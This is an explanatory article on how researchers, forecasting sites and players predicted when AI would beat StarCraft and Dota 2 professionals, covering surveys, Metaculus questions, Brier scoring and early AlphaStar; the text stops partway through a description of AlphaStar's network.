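# Forecasts of AI Beating Professionals at StarCraft and Dota 2

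## StarCraft, Dota 2 and how a forecast is judged

StarCraft and Dota 2 are computer games that professionals play for prize money and large audiences. Both are real-time strategy games, in which players gather resources, build and fight without taking turns. In 2016, a program from the laboratory DeepMind beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. From that year on, researchers, forecasting sites and AI companies predicted when a machine would beat professionals at StarCraft and Dota 2 too. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two StarCraft II professionals in matches that the laboratory made public in January 2019, and OpenAI Five, from the company OpenAI, beat the Dota 2 world champions that April. People still disagree about whether those wins fulfilled the predictions, because the machines did not play under the conditions of an ordinary professional match.

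### How the games work

Blizzard Entertainment released the original StarCraft in 1998 and its sequel, StarCraft II, in 2010. Competitive matches are usually one against one. Each player chooses one of three races, Terran, Zerg or Protoss, which differ in their units, strengths and weaknesses, and most professionals specialise in one of them. A player starts with a few workers, who gather minerals and gas. The player uses these to construct buildings, which produce more workers, an army and better technology. A player wins by eliminating all of the opponent's buildings, according to *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper with which DeepMind and Blizzard opened the game to AI researchers.

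Much of the strategy is deciding how to divide resources between the economy and the army. A player who invests only in workers may lose to an early attack, and one who prepares for an attack that never comes falls behind. Under the fog of war, players see only the parts of the map near their own units or buildings, so they have to send out scouts and guess at the rest of what the opponent is doing.

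Dota 2, which Valve released in 2013, is played by two teams of five on a square map with bases in opposite corners. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, walk from each base towards the other, and players collect gold from them to buy items that strengthen their heroes. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of its system, the game ends when one team destroys the "ancient", a structure inside the enemy base. Dota 2 also has fog of war, though teammates share what they see.

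Before a professional Dota 2 match, the teams take turns choosing heroes in a phase called the draft. They choose from the hero pool, which held 117 heroes in 2019. Some heroes work well together and some counter others, so the draft can substantially raise or lower a team's chances of winning.

### Why they looked harder than chess or Go

Chess and Go programs had relied heavily on search, which means calculating ahead through possible moves. The newer games were so large that this looked hopeless. The figures below for chess, Go and Dota 2 come from Berner and colleagues and from OpenAI's first post about its five-hero team (2018). Those for StarCraft II come from Vinyals and colleagues and from *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a later DeepMind study of recorded human games.

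| Game | Length in moves or steps | Actions available at each | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40 or 80 moves | about 35 | none |
| Go | about 150 moves | about 250 | none |
| StarCraft II | about 15,000 steps (11 minutes) | 10⁸ to 10²⁶ | fog of war |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 steps (45 minutes) | 1,000 to 80,000 | fog of war |

The ranges come more from different ways of counting than from uncertainty. The chess range of 40 to 80 moves presumably depends on whether a turn by each side counts as one move or two. For StarCraft II, the lower number covers single point-and-click commands on a coarse screen, and the higher one covers whole orders, including the choice of which units carry them out. The Dota 2 figure of 1,000 leaves out continuous choices, such as the exact spot to aim at. A human StarCraft II player acts on only about one step in twelve, or about 1,250 times in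 an average game. The longest games last an hour.

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) cites an even larger estimate of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible states for StarCraft, compared with roughly 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) still uses the StarCraft number.

Such counts probably exaggerate the gap. OpenAI pointed out that most single actions in Dota 2 hardly matter, whereas almost every move in chess or Go is strategic. The other difficulties seem more serious. The effect of a decision about what to build may not be clear until the armies meet many minutes later, which makes it hard for a learning system to work out which of thousands of actions won the game. The system must also act on incomplete information in real time, and StarCraft II advances 22.4 steps every second. In 2017 even amateurs could beat the best StarCraft programs, and the learning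 systems that Vinyals and colleagues trained on the full game made no significant progress.

### Speed, ratings, interfaces and self-play

Actions per minute (APM) is the number of commands a player issues in a minute. Vinyals and colleagues put the human range at about 30 to 300, roughly increasing with skill, and say professionals often spike above 500. Effective APM leaves out redundant commands, such as those from pressing the same key several times. Programs don't have the physical limits of human players, and according to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post announcing the system's first wins, most existing StarCraft programs kept up thousands or even tens of thousands of APM.

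Speed matters most in micromanagement, the precise control of individual units in a fight. A player might pull each damaged soldier back just before it dies and send it in again a moment later. Someone who could do this for every soldier at once could beat a larger army with ordinary strategy.

StarCraft II's online ladder is a public ranking system that pairs players of similar strength. It estimates each player's strength from wins and losses as a matchmaking rating (MMR), much like the Elo rating in chess. The scale runs from roughly 0 to 7,000, and Mathieu and colleagues found that a rating above 3,500 put a player in the top 22 percent. Dota 2 also uses MMR, but on a different scale, so ratings from the two games can't be compared directly. In 2018, OpenAI placed a Dota 2 rating of 2,500 at the 46th percentile and 5,500 at the 99th.

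A human playing StarCraft II sees one part of the map in detail through a movable camera, and the whole map only in a small, coarse overview. A program with a raw interface receives data on all visible units at once, so it can follow fights in several places, though it still cannot see through the fog of war. A program with a camera interface gets detailed information and can take most actions only in the part of the map on view, and it must use an action to look elsewhere. In Dota 2, Berner and colleagues' system received about 16,000 values at every step without having to search for them, much like a StarCraft II program with a raw interface. A human could obtain all of this information, but would have to click around the map to find it.

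In self-play, a system learns by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. OpenAI Five played 80 percent of its training games against its current self and 20 percent against older versions. Self-play provides unlimited opponents of about the right strength, but the system may never face a strategy that none of its versions tried. If a human finds such a strategy and the system does not correct the weakness, the human has an exploit, a way to beat the system repeatedly.

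### Stating, resolving and scoring a forecast

A forecaster can give the probability that something will happen by a certain date, or name the date by which it has a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened. In principle these are the same kind of statement, since both give points on a single curve showing the probability that the event has occurred by each date. But when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, used both forms in a survey of machine-learning researchers that included a question on StarCraft, the choice of form affected the answers to all their prediction questions. They knew of no clear evidence on which form gave more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

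A forecaster who gives 2030 as a 50 percent date thinks the event is as likely to happen by then as to happen later or never. Readers can easily mistake that date for the year in which the forecaster expects the event. If the event happens in 2027, that doesn't by itself make the forecast bad.

Resolving a forecasting question means deciding, under its stated criteria, whether and when the event happened. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, requires questions to be specified so carefully that everyone knows beforehand which outcomes count. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to consider how their criteria would apply if something unexpected happened, and allow only the site's administrators to resolve questions. Surveys and company announcements usually have nobody in that role, so readers must apply the wording themselves and may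 reach different conclusions.

Once a question has a resolution, the Brier score measures how far the forecast was off. It is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ the probability given in forecast i and oᵢ its outcome. A lower score is better. If a forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on Saturday and 30 percent on Sunday, and it rains only on Saturday, then Saturday contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and Sunday (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The score is their average, 0.065. Forecasting 50 percent for both days would have given a score of 0.25.

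The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a simpler rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome, and rejects it because it is not "proper". Under that rule, a forecaster who believes there is an 80 percent chance of rain would do best by announcing 100 percent. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.20 for announcing 100 percent and 0.16 for announcing 80 percent.

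The Brier score has two limits when used for forecasts about a single event. A 50 percent forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens, so applying the score at a forecast's 50 percent date cannot show whether that date was a good one. The score also depends on how the judge resolves the event. If only a few drops fell on Saturday, the forecaster's 80 percent chance of rain scores 0.04 if the judge counts that as rain and 0.64 if not.

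### What "beats professionals" leaves open

A forecast that a machine will "beat professionals" at StarCraft or Dota 2 has the same trouble as the few drops of rain. Unless the question says more, it leaves at least these details undecided:

- Which players. The word "professional" covers world champions and people far below them. A StarCraft specialist in one race is a weaker opponent when playing another, and five strong Dota 2 players who have never trained together are not a professional team.
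- How many games. A short match can show great skill, but Berner and colleagues accept that one win over the champions does not prove a system can handle the variety of challenges that people can devise. More games give opponents time to look for an exploit.
- What the machine sees: the raw state of every visible unit, or only what a camera shows.
- How fast it acts. A limit on average APM still allows short bursts beyond any human, and reaction time is a separate matter again. Korzekwa (2020), writing for the research group AI Impacts, judged that AI would compare less favourably with human StarCraft players if it could not give commands faster than they can.
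- Which version of the game. In StarCraft II this means the maps and races; in Dota 2, above all the hero pool. OpenAI Five's Dota 2 had 17 heroes instead of 117 and lacked several items that let a player control more than one unit.

Canaan and colleagues also count differences in playing experience, prior knowledge, computing power, emotions and common sense, and conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. Nobody could resolve a forecast by that standard. But before anyone makes a prediction, the question's writer can require a camera, cap the number of commands per second or fix the number of games.

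## What AI researchers predicted about StarCraft in surveys

In May and June 2016, soon after Lee Sedol's defeat at Go, Grace and colleagues asked 1,634 machine-learning researchers when machines would outperform people at various kinds of work. All of them had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and 352 (about 21 percent) replied. The survey covered 32 "milestones", specific tasks such as folding laundry, writing a school essay, winning at poker and beating the best players at StarCraft II.

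Grace and colleagues asked each respondent about only some of the milestones, chosen at random. StarCraft went to 24 people, the smallest group for any milestone. They were machine-learning researchers in general, not specialists in game-playing programs, and some may never have watched a StarCraft match.

The lists in the 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 surveys had no milestone for Dota 2, so this series contains no forecast for that game.

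### What the StarCraft question required

The task was for an AI system to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time" when "given a video of the screen". Respondents also got a short note on what makes the game hard, including the need to plan far ahead, for example by preparing a surprise attack and then hiding it.

The full wording appears in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), an article on the 2022 and 2023 repeats of the survey. In the 2016 survey's own paper, the sentence breaks off after "at least 50". This looks like a typesetting accident, since the software most researchers in the field use treats a percent sign as the start of a comment and drops the rest of the line. Readers who know the forecast only from that paper haven't seen the condition about video. The 2016 respondents very probably did see it,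 because Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) write in the preprint of the later article that they made only minor edits to the descriptions between 2016 and 2022.

The question is more specific than "beats professionals". The opponents must be the best players in the world, and a single lucky win isn't enough. The video condition rules out both a raw interface and a camera interface that supplies data about the units in view, because the system would have to recognise those units from the picture as a human does. The question doesn't limit actions per minute, so a machine that won through inhuman micromanagement would still qualify. It also doesn't specify the number of games, the maps or the races.

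Respondents estimated when the task would become "feasible", meaning that a laboratory with top resources could build a system for it in under a year. They were told to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to try. This makes the forecast hard to refute. If no machine has beaten the best players by a certain date, the task may be too hard, or it may only be that no large laboratory has spent a year on it. A success is more informative because it shows that the task was feasible by then, and perhaps some months earlier.

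### The answers in 2016

Half of the StarCraft group, 12 people, answered in the fixed-probability form. They named the number of years until the milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other 12 answered in the fixed-year form, giving the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The 2016 paper gives the middle horizon as 25 years, but the published answers are for 20.)

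The answers themselves come from Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, who ran the 2019 survey and tabulated the 2016 data for comparison. In the fixed-probability form, the medians were:

- 2 years for a 10 percent chance, or 2018
- 5 years for a 50 percent chance, or 2021
- 10 years for a 90 percent chance, or 2026

Respondents disagreed widely. Their answers for the 50 percent date ranged from 2 to 60 years, with the middle half between 4 and 8.5. With only 12 respondents, a different random sample could easily have produced a median of four or eight years.

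Respondents who were asked how likely the StarCraft milestone was within a fixed number of years gave a median chance of 55 percent within 10 years, 85 percent within 20 and 97 percent within 50. Their answers also varied widely. One respondent put the chance within 10 years at 5 percent, and another put it at 100 percent.

The two forms of the question produced very different forecasts for ten years out. The typical fixed-probability respondent thought the milestone 90 percent likely to be feasible by 2026, while the typical fixed-year respondent thought it 55 percent likely. The 50 percent date was 2021 in the first form and a little before 2026 in the second. Some of this difference could be chance, because the groups were small. But Grace and colleagues found in 2016, and again in 2022 and 2023, that the fixed-year form produced systematically later forecasts. Perhaps people take the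 numbers in a question as a hint, and someone who reads "10, 20 and 50 years" starts to think in decades. Many respondents evidently had no settled view of when the StarCraft milestone would be feasible before they read the question.

### Why sources give different years for the same survey

The journalist Lubin, in *Experts Predict When A.I. Will Beat Humans In Everything*, told readers that machines would probably win at StarCraft after six years. That number comes from the 2016 paper, and it is not the median of anybody's answers. Grace and colleagues calculated it in three steps:

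1. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, which gave that person's probability for every future date. The curve was a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and rises towards 100 percent.
2. They averaged the curves of all respondents, from both forms of the question. If one person's curve stood at 80 percent in 2022 and another's at 20 percent, the average of those two would be 50 percent.
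3. They read off the date at which the average curve reached 50 percent.

The result is later than five years mainly because it includes the fixed-year answers, which were more cautious. StarCraft still had the fourth-earliest expected date, after Angry Birds, poker and folding laundry.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the same answers by taking the median of each of the gamma curve's two parameters, shape and scale, across respondents and drawing a single curve from the two medians. They preferred this method partly because extreme answers affect it less. This method moved the 50 percent date from mid-2022 to early 2023, but it changed the uncertainty much more. Averaging the curves put a 25 percent chance at 2018.7 and a 75 percent chance at 2033.3, almost 15 years apart. With the median parameters, those dates were 2020.5 and 2027.2, less than seven years apart.

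*Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander's essay comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys, lists 2020 for StarCraft. The tables from Zhang and colleagues cover 20 of the 2016 milestones, and for 19 of them Alexander's year equals 2016 plus the fixed-probability median. The exception is StarCraft, whose median of 5 years would give 2021. Alexander may have made a mistake or used a slightly different set of valid answers. In a group of 12, leaving out one person could shift the median by a year.

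| Who gives the figure | What it measures | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander | apparently the fixed-probability median | 2020 |
| Zhang and colleagues | median of 12 fixed-probability answers | 2021 |
| Grace and colleagues, Lubin | average of all respondents' curves | 2022 |
| Zhang and colleagues | curve with median shape and scale | 2023.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 fixed-year answers (55 percent within 10 years) | shortly before 2026 |

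All five figures come from the same 24 people, or from half of them. An advantage of using the fixed-probability medians to test the forecast is that they are dates respondents actually gave, not estimates from a fitted curve. But they leave out the half of the group that was less optimistic.

### The 2019 survey asked about Angry Birds instead

Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in September and October 2019, just after AlphaStar's first wins, and included 296 of them in the forecasting analysis. StarCraft was not among the milestones they asked about, so the survey doesn't show whether those wins changed researchers' minds about the game. Zhang and colleagues did not consider the matter closed, and they wrote in their 2022 paper that AlphaStar came close to the StarCraft milestone without beating the very best players.

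Zhang and colleagues' question about beating the best humans at a video game concerned Angry Birds, in which the player uses a catapult to knock down towers of blocks. Respondents in 2016 gave AI a 50 percent chance of doing this by mid-2020, while new respondents in 2019 gave it the same chance by late 2022. The later date may partly reflect the wording, since Zhang and colleagues asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public" rather than when it would be feasible. They chose this standard because outsiders can check it, but it is harder to meet.

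Two other milestones involved video games. The 50 percent date for outperforming professional testers on all Atari games moved from late 2033 to early 2024. In March 2020, about six months after the survey, DeepMind announced a system that did this. The other milestone, finishing open-world games such as Minecraft faster than any human, was new, and respondents gave it a 50 percent date in mid-2025. Researchers' forecasts about games did not all move in the same direction after 2016.

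Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. Eight of these had the Angry Birds question both times. As a group, the eight moved their 50 percent date earlier, from late 2024 to late 2021, while the date from the new respondents was later than in 2016. Averaging the eight people's curves gives a smaller shift, from early 2022 to early 2021. Eight people are too few to conclude much from either shift, and across all milestones the recontacted group showed no statistically significant change.

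The revised date was also too early. In June 2022, Zhang and colleagues reported that no program had yet beaten the best humans in the Angry Birds competition. They relayed the organisers' suggestion that current methods were poorly suited to the task because the programs received only video. The StarCraft question had the same restriction.

### StarCraft again in 2022 and 2023

Grace and colleagues asked about StarCraft again in the summer of 2022, three years after AlphaStar's matches. They surveyed 738 researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and kept all the old milestones, including any they thought a machine had already met. Alexander gives the new 50 percent date for StarCraft as 2025. Like the 2016 dates in the same essay, it is probably a fixed-probability median, which would mean the typical respondent answered "three years".

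In October 2023, Grace and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues. Each task received around 250 estimates, about ten times as many as StarCraft had in 2016. In the combined forecast, all but six of 39 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The six exceptions, listed in the preprint, include mathematical research, machine-learning research and house wiring. StarCraft is not one of them, so it had at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033.

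In a chart in the 2025 article, Grace and colleagues ranked the repeated milestones by how much earlier their forecast dates had become since 2022, and StarCraft came last. Forecasts for 11 of the 32 repeated tasks had moved later, so StarCraft must have been among them, and its forecast apparently moved later by more than any other. The chart combines both forms of the question, so its 2022 forecast for StarCraft may differ from the 2025 date that Alexander lists.

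The direction of this change was odd, because ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys and the 32 dates moved one year earlier on average.

### Does the date simply move with the calendar?

Alexander noticed that many of the 2022 forecasts gave dates about as many years away as the 2016 forecasts had. He thinks respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable and don't really work out a date. In any year, a respondent can answer "six years" to convey that a problem is hard but not impossible and that the people working on it deserve support. Alexander compares the habit to Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away.

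To measure the effect, Alexander calculated how far each predicted date had moved in the six years between the surveys. A shift of zero would mean that researchers still predicted the same date, and a shift of six years would mean that they still thought the milestone was the same number of years away. The median shift was three years. The StarCraft date moved five years, from 2020 to 2025, which makes it look like a good example of the effect. If the 2016 median was really 2021, as the tables from Zhang and colleagues indicate, the date moved four years.

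But the date would have moved under perfectly sound reasoning too. Someone who in 2016 gave StarCraft a 50 percent chance by 2021, and who in 2022 believed that no machine could yet do it, could not go on naming 2021. The 2016 medians allow a rough calculation of what such a person should have said. They rise from 50 percent after 5 years to 90 percent after 10, or about 8 percentage points a year. After 6 years, in mid-2022, the chance would have reached 58 percent, leaving 42 percent for later dates. The new 50 percent date is the point at which half of that remainder is used up:

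58% + (42% ÷ 2) = 79%

The line reaches 79 percent in early 2025, about 8.6 years after the first survey. This matches the date respondents gave in 2022. If they had again predicted a wait of five years, they would have said 2027, or 2026 using Alexander's figure for 2016.

| Assumption about the 2022 respondents | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| They keep the 2016 date | 2021, already past |
| They keep the 2016 curve and note that the milestone is still unmet | about 2025 |
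| They keep the 2016 distance of five years | 2027 |
| What they answered, according to Alexander | 2025 |

This match deserves limited weight because the 2016 medians come from 12 people and the straight line between them is only an approximation. Alexander also counts just 45 repeat participants among about 740, so few respondents were revising their own earlier forecasts. Still, the calculation shows that StarCraft is poor evidence for the habit Alexander describes, since a careful forecaster would have moved the date by about as much.

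The better evidence comes from milestones that a machine had already met. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker, and all three judges Alexander consulted agreed that this met the poker milestone, yet the 2022 respondents expected it to be met in 2027. The same judges ruled that ChatGPT met five more milestones three months after the survey, when respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. Sound updating can't explain the poker answer, so those respondents either had not heard about Pluribus's win or were doing something like what Alexander suggests.

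That test can't be used for StarCraft, because people disagree about whether AlphaStar met the milestone. A researcher who thought it had should have answered "zero years" in 2022, while one who thought the milestone required video input and wins against the very best players could reasonably have answered "three". The median respondent treated StarCraft as unsolved, but we can't tell from the answer alone whether that person had weighed AlphaStar's results or had never heard of them.

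## What forecasting sites and StarCraft researchers predicted

Metaculus had a StarCraft question of its own and, unlike the surveys' question, it received an official ruling.

### The "impressive defeat" question

On Metaculus, 258 people made forecasts on *When will an AI system score an impressive defeat of a professional*, a question about StarCraft II. Their combined forecast had a median of 8 August 2019, with the middle 50% of the distribution between 29 January 2019 and 29 July 2020. The question resolved as 24 January 2019, the day DeepMind announced AlphaStar's first wins.

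That was six and a half months before the median and five days before the middle half began, so the forecasters had given slightly less than a one in four chance to a result that early. The miss was modest, and the community's "baseline score" on the question was 22.5, where zero is roughly the score for spreading probability evenly over all the available dates.

Judging by its title, the question set a much lower bar than the survey, since the opponent could be any professional and there was no mention of video input or the world's best players. But "impressive" is a matter of opinion. AlphaStar won all ten of its test games against two professionals in December 2018, though it lost a live game to one of them on the day of the announcement. Most people would call the ten wins impressive, but someone who attributed them to inhuman speed might not. Ten months later, a Metaculus question by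 the user SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050 (2019), *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*, used the opponent's ranking as the criterion instead.

The resolution date is also the date of an announcement rather than a match. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch on 12 December 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz on 19 December, and that DeepMind kept both results secret until 24 January 2019. Anyone who made a forecast in the last weeks before the announcement was therefore predicting when DeepMind would disclose a win that had already happened.

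The median and quartiles describe the forecast at a single moment, so they can't show whether it changed in the final days. PC Gamer's *Blizzard will show off Google's Deepmind AI in StarCraft 2* gave forecasters a hint by reporting that a demonstration was coming "later this week". If the question was still open then, few forecasters can have taken this to mean a win over a professional, because the combined forecast still put more than three quarters of its probability on later dates.

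Despite the early result, if Metaculus users had a general bias about AI, it was towards expecting too much. Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, checked their forecasts in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*. Of the seven AI questions about dates that had resolved, six did so earlier than forecast, five of them before the forecast's 25 percent date. But that count favours early events because it leaves out questions whose events haven't happened yet. Dillon therefore went through all 41 date questions, including the unresolved ones. Forecasters had given five of them at least a 75 percent chance of resolving by the time of his analysis, but only two had. They also expected about 17 of the yes-or-no questions about AI developments to resolve as yes, and 11 did.

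### A question about Dota 2

Metaculus asked about one Dota 2 event, the game's world championship. In *Will OpenAI Five win the majority of its DotA 2 matches at The International?*, 48 forecasters gave OpenAI's system an 89 percent chance of winning most of its games there. The system lost both of its games, as OpenAI reported in *The International 2018* (2018). The forecast's Brier score was therefore 0.79, far worse than the 0.25 that a 50 percent forecast would have received.

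The Metaculus forecasters had some reason for their confidence. On 5 August, less than three weeks before those defeats, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against a team that OpenAI (2018) placed at the 99.95th percentile of players. Four of the team's five members had played professionally. OpenAI was less confident than the forecasters, and had presented the match as a test of whether it had "any hope" of reaching the top professionals' level by The International. The win was weak evidence of how the system would do there, because the opponents were much stronger, a third party chose the heroes, and OpenAI had lifted another restriction on the game.

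Dillon's review mentions one more Dota 2 question, about whether there would be a controversy around OpenAI Five's April 2019 match. Neither question was about when a machine would beat Dota 2 professionals, so there is no Dota 2 equivalent of Metaculus' median date for StarCraft.

### What StarCraft bots could do before AlphaStar

Much of the public evidence about StarCraft came from tournaments between bots, programs that play the game. AIIDE, an academic conference on AI and digital entertainment, held the first in 2010, according to *StarCraft AI Competition*, by Farooq, Oh and colleagues. Oriol Vinyals, who later led DeepMind's StarCraft II project, was on the winning team, from the University of California, Berkeley. Its bot built large numbers of Mutalisks, a flying Zerg unit, and mostly followed rules the team had written. Only its control of the Mutalisks in fights was learned. In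 *Checking in with the DeepMind StarCraft II Team* (Groot, 2018), Vinyals said that such bots know one, two or three ways to open a game, so an opponent can study them and find a weakness.

Strong human players easily beat StarCraft bots. David Churchill, the computer scientist who ran the AIIDE tournament, also matched bots against top-ranked people, and as of April 2016 those games had not "even been close", according to *Computers That Crush Humans at Games Might Have Met Their Match* (Cheng, 2016). Some bots switched between decisions so often that their units moved back and forth on the spot.

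On 31 October 2017, Sejong University in Seoul set four bots against Song Byung-gu, who had won the World Cyber Games in 2007. One bot came from Sejong, one from Facebook and the others from Australia and Norway. Song beat all four in 27 minutes of play. The Norwegian bot made poor decisions and lost even though it issued 19,000 commands a minute, according to the BBC's *Human trounces AI bots at StarCraft video game*. Top players reach about 600.

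In *AI still has long way to go* (Lee, 2017), Song said that the bots played in a stereotyped way and had gaps in their decision-making during combat. Kim Kyung-joong, who led the Sejong team, had expected to lose. The team's bot followed a script and could not learn, and it had lost most of its practice games against 20 human players.

Bots with hand-written rules were still winning a year later. SAIDA, a Samsung bot that picked a prepared strategy to suit its opponent's approach, won the 2018 AIIDE tournament, according to MIT Technology Review's *An old-fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout*. Teams from Facebook and China that used machine learning came second and third. Churchill said "We aren't even close" when asked how the bots compared with professionals.

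The AIIDE bots played the original StarCraft, but DeepMind was working on StarCraft II, where learning systems improved much faster. In 2017, DeepMind's program could not beat even the easiest opponent built into the game, Motherboard reported. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent then built a program that won more than 90 percent of its games against the top built-in opponents, according to the South China Morning Post's *StarCraft II's best bots crushed by Tencent's AI algorithms*. Some of those opponents cheat by seeing the whole map or gathering resources faster than a player can. On 3 November 2018, Vinyals showed an audience at BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, that DeepMind's system could also beat the hardest built-in opponent. When someone asked whether people could play against it that day, Vinyals said it was "still a bit early in the research", but AlphaStar beat TLO less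 than six weeks later.

A forecaster at the end of 2018 could therefore draw different conclusions depending on which game they followed. In the original StarCraft, eight years of bot tournaments had produced programs that professionals still beat with ease. In StarCraft II, a well-funded laboratory had lost every game at first but beat the hardest built-in opponent little more than a year later, though that was still far from beating a professional.

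### Predictions by players and researchers

Some professional players thought the game demanded things a machine could not do. Eugene Kim, who Cheng said was widely regarded as the world's best player in 2016, said a computer would have to "learn how to lie". A player might fake weakness on one side of the map while gathering an army on the other. Churchill answered that a program needs no special talent for this, because if pretending to be weak or strong is the way to win, a good enough program will find it like any other strategy. He also pointed out that the human champions of checkers, chess and Go had all wrongly said computers would not beat them.

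In 2017, MIT Technology Review's *StarCraft pros are ready to battle AI* put the question to two other leading players. Byun Hyun Woo, the 2016 StarCraft II world champion, was 24 and did not expect a machine to beat a professional in his lifetime. He thought programs reacted badly to surprises and could not combine short-term with long-term decisions, and he planned to win by blocking the machine's scouts and playing unconventionally. Lee Jaedong, a recently retired professional, was less confident, because machines never tire and can act much faster than people. Lee wanted a cap on the machine's speed, but Byun thought any handicap would defeat the purpose of the contest.

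Churchill estimated in the same article that a program would beat a professional like Byun or Lee in five to ten years. In August he told WIRED it could take five years, the lower end of that range (*Google DeepMind AI Declares Galactic War on StarCraft*, 2017). Both times he warned that experts had said much the same about Go just before AlphaGo appeared. Motherboard reported that "AI researchers" expected a win in about five years, but it was probably repeating Churchill's guess, since its report draws on WIRED's article. Martin Rooijackers, who built the bot LetaBot, gave WIRED no date. He thought that copying human games would not be enough and that programs would need styles suited to their own strengths, such as multitasking.

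Song gave a shorter estimate after his four wins in Seoul. He thought humans might start losing in less than three to four years if Google, Facebook and others put more people on the problem. He gave little weight to the bots' poor results because so little effort had been made so far. DeepMind had already announced its project a year earlier, in Vinyals (2016), *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*.

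The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made the boldest of the dated predictions. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) reports that in early 2017 he gave a 50 percent chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, and that he later turned the forecast into a bet. The bet was awkward to settle because AlphaStar beat both professionals before the deadline, but DeepMind kept the wins secret until after it had passed. A 50 percent forecast gets the same Brier score whether or not those wins count, but the outcome of the bet depends on whether they do.

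Brundage's other forecasts give little reason to credit him with special insight into StarCraft. He gave a 60 percent chance that one of the top three bots in the 2017 tournament would use deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, but the best bot that did so came fourth. His average Brier score for all the 2017 forecasts he could resolve was 0.22, which he called slightly better than chance.

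Vinyals knew more about DeepMind's progress than any of these people and made no prediction. When Groot asked him in March 2018 whether the system would become better than any human could be, Vinyals said the approach could scale, because a learning system might pick up far more tactics than anyone could program. He said of the very best players, "I cannot predict whether we will be able to beat them or not." At that stage, an untrained agent would move the camera away from its base and fail to find its way back. His uncertainty fits how early the work was, though he may also have been careful about what he said in public.

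| When | Who | What the machine would do | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Brundage | beat a professional | 50 percent by the end of 2018 |
| Spring or summer 2017 | Churchill | beat a professional like Byun or Lee | 2022 to 2027 |
| Spring or summer 2017 | Byun | beat a professional | not in his lifetime |
| August 2017 | Churchill | "beat a human", presumably a professional | 2022 |
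| October 2017 | Song | win matches against humans | before late 2021, given more investment |
| March 2018 | Vinyals | beat the very best players | no prediction |
| By January 2019 | Metaculus forecasters | impressively defeat a professional | median August 2019 |

The dates are not fully comparable because the forecasters used different standards. Brundage counted a win over any professional, while Churchill had players at the level of a world champion in mind. AlphaStar's first wins could therefore prove Byun wrong without settling Vinyals' question. The estimates for beating a professional also varied more with the evidence people used than with how well they knew the game. Churchill, who had watched bots lose for years, gave later dates than Song, who thought the losses mainly reflected a lack of investment.

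In January and February 2019, after AlphaStar's performance, Korzekwa polled 20 friends, colleagues and members of a Facebook group about when they had expected it. Eight had expected it around that time, seven later and one earlier, while four had no expectation. On average, weighted by expertise, they had expected it nine months later than it came. People who already know an outcome tend to remember having expected it, so the respondents may have been more surprised than they reported.

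Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, was more surprised. In October 2019, after AlphaStar had reached the top rank of the public ladder, he told Scientific American (*AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*) that he had not expected AI to be "essentially" superhuman at the game so soon, "maybe not for another couple of years". That implied about 2021, close to the survey's median. Churchill called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program yet after the same results, but thought it was nowhere near world-champion level.

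## AlphaStar against two professionals, December 2018 to January 2019

An early version of AlphaStar won the games that settled Metaculus' StarCraft question. It played only Protoss against Protoss and had trained on a single map. DeepMind first trained a neural network to imitate human players, then had many copies of it improve by playing one another.

### Learning from human games

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through a long chain of calculations. Training adjusts the numbers in those calculations, called parameters, and AlphaStar's network had about 70 million of them. Its input was a list of all visible units with properties such as position and health, and its output was a complete order. DeepMind combined several components:

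- A transformer, the kind of network that also underlies today's language models, related each unit on the list to the others.
- A memory called an LSTM carried information forward, so a building that AlphaStar had scouted minutes earlier could still affect what it did.
- An output stage composed each order piece by piece, including the type of action, the units to carry it out and the target. It also chose how long to wait before the next action.

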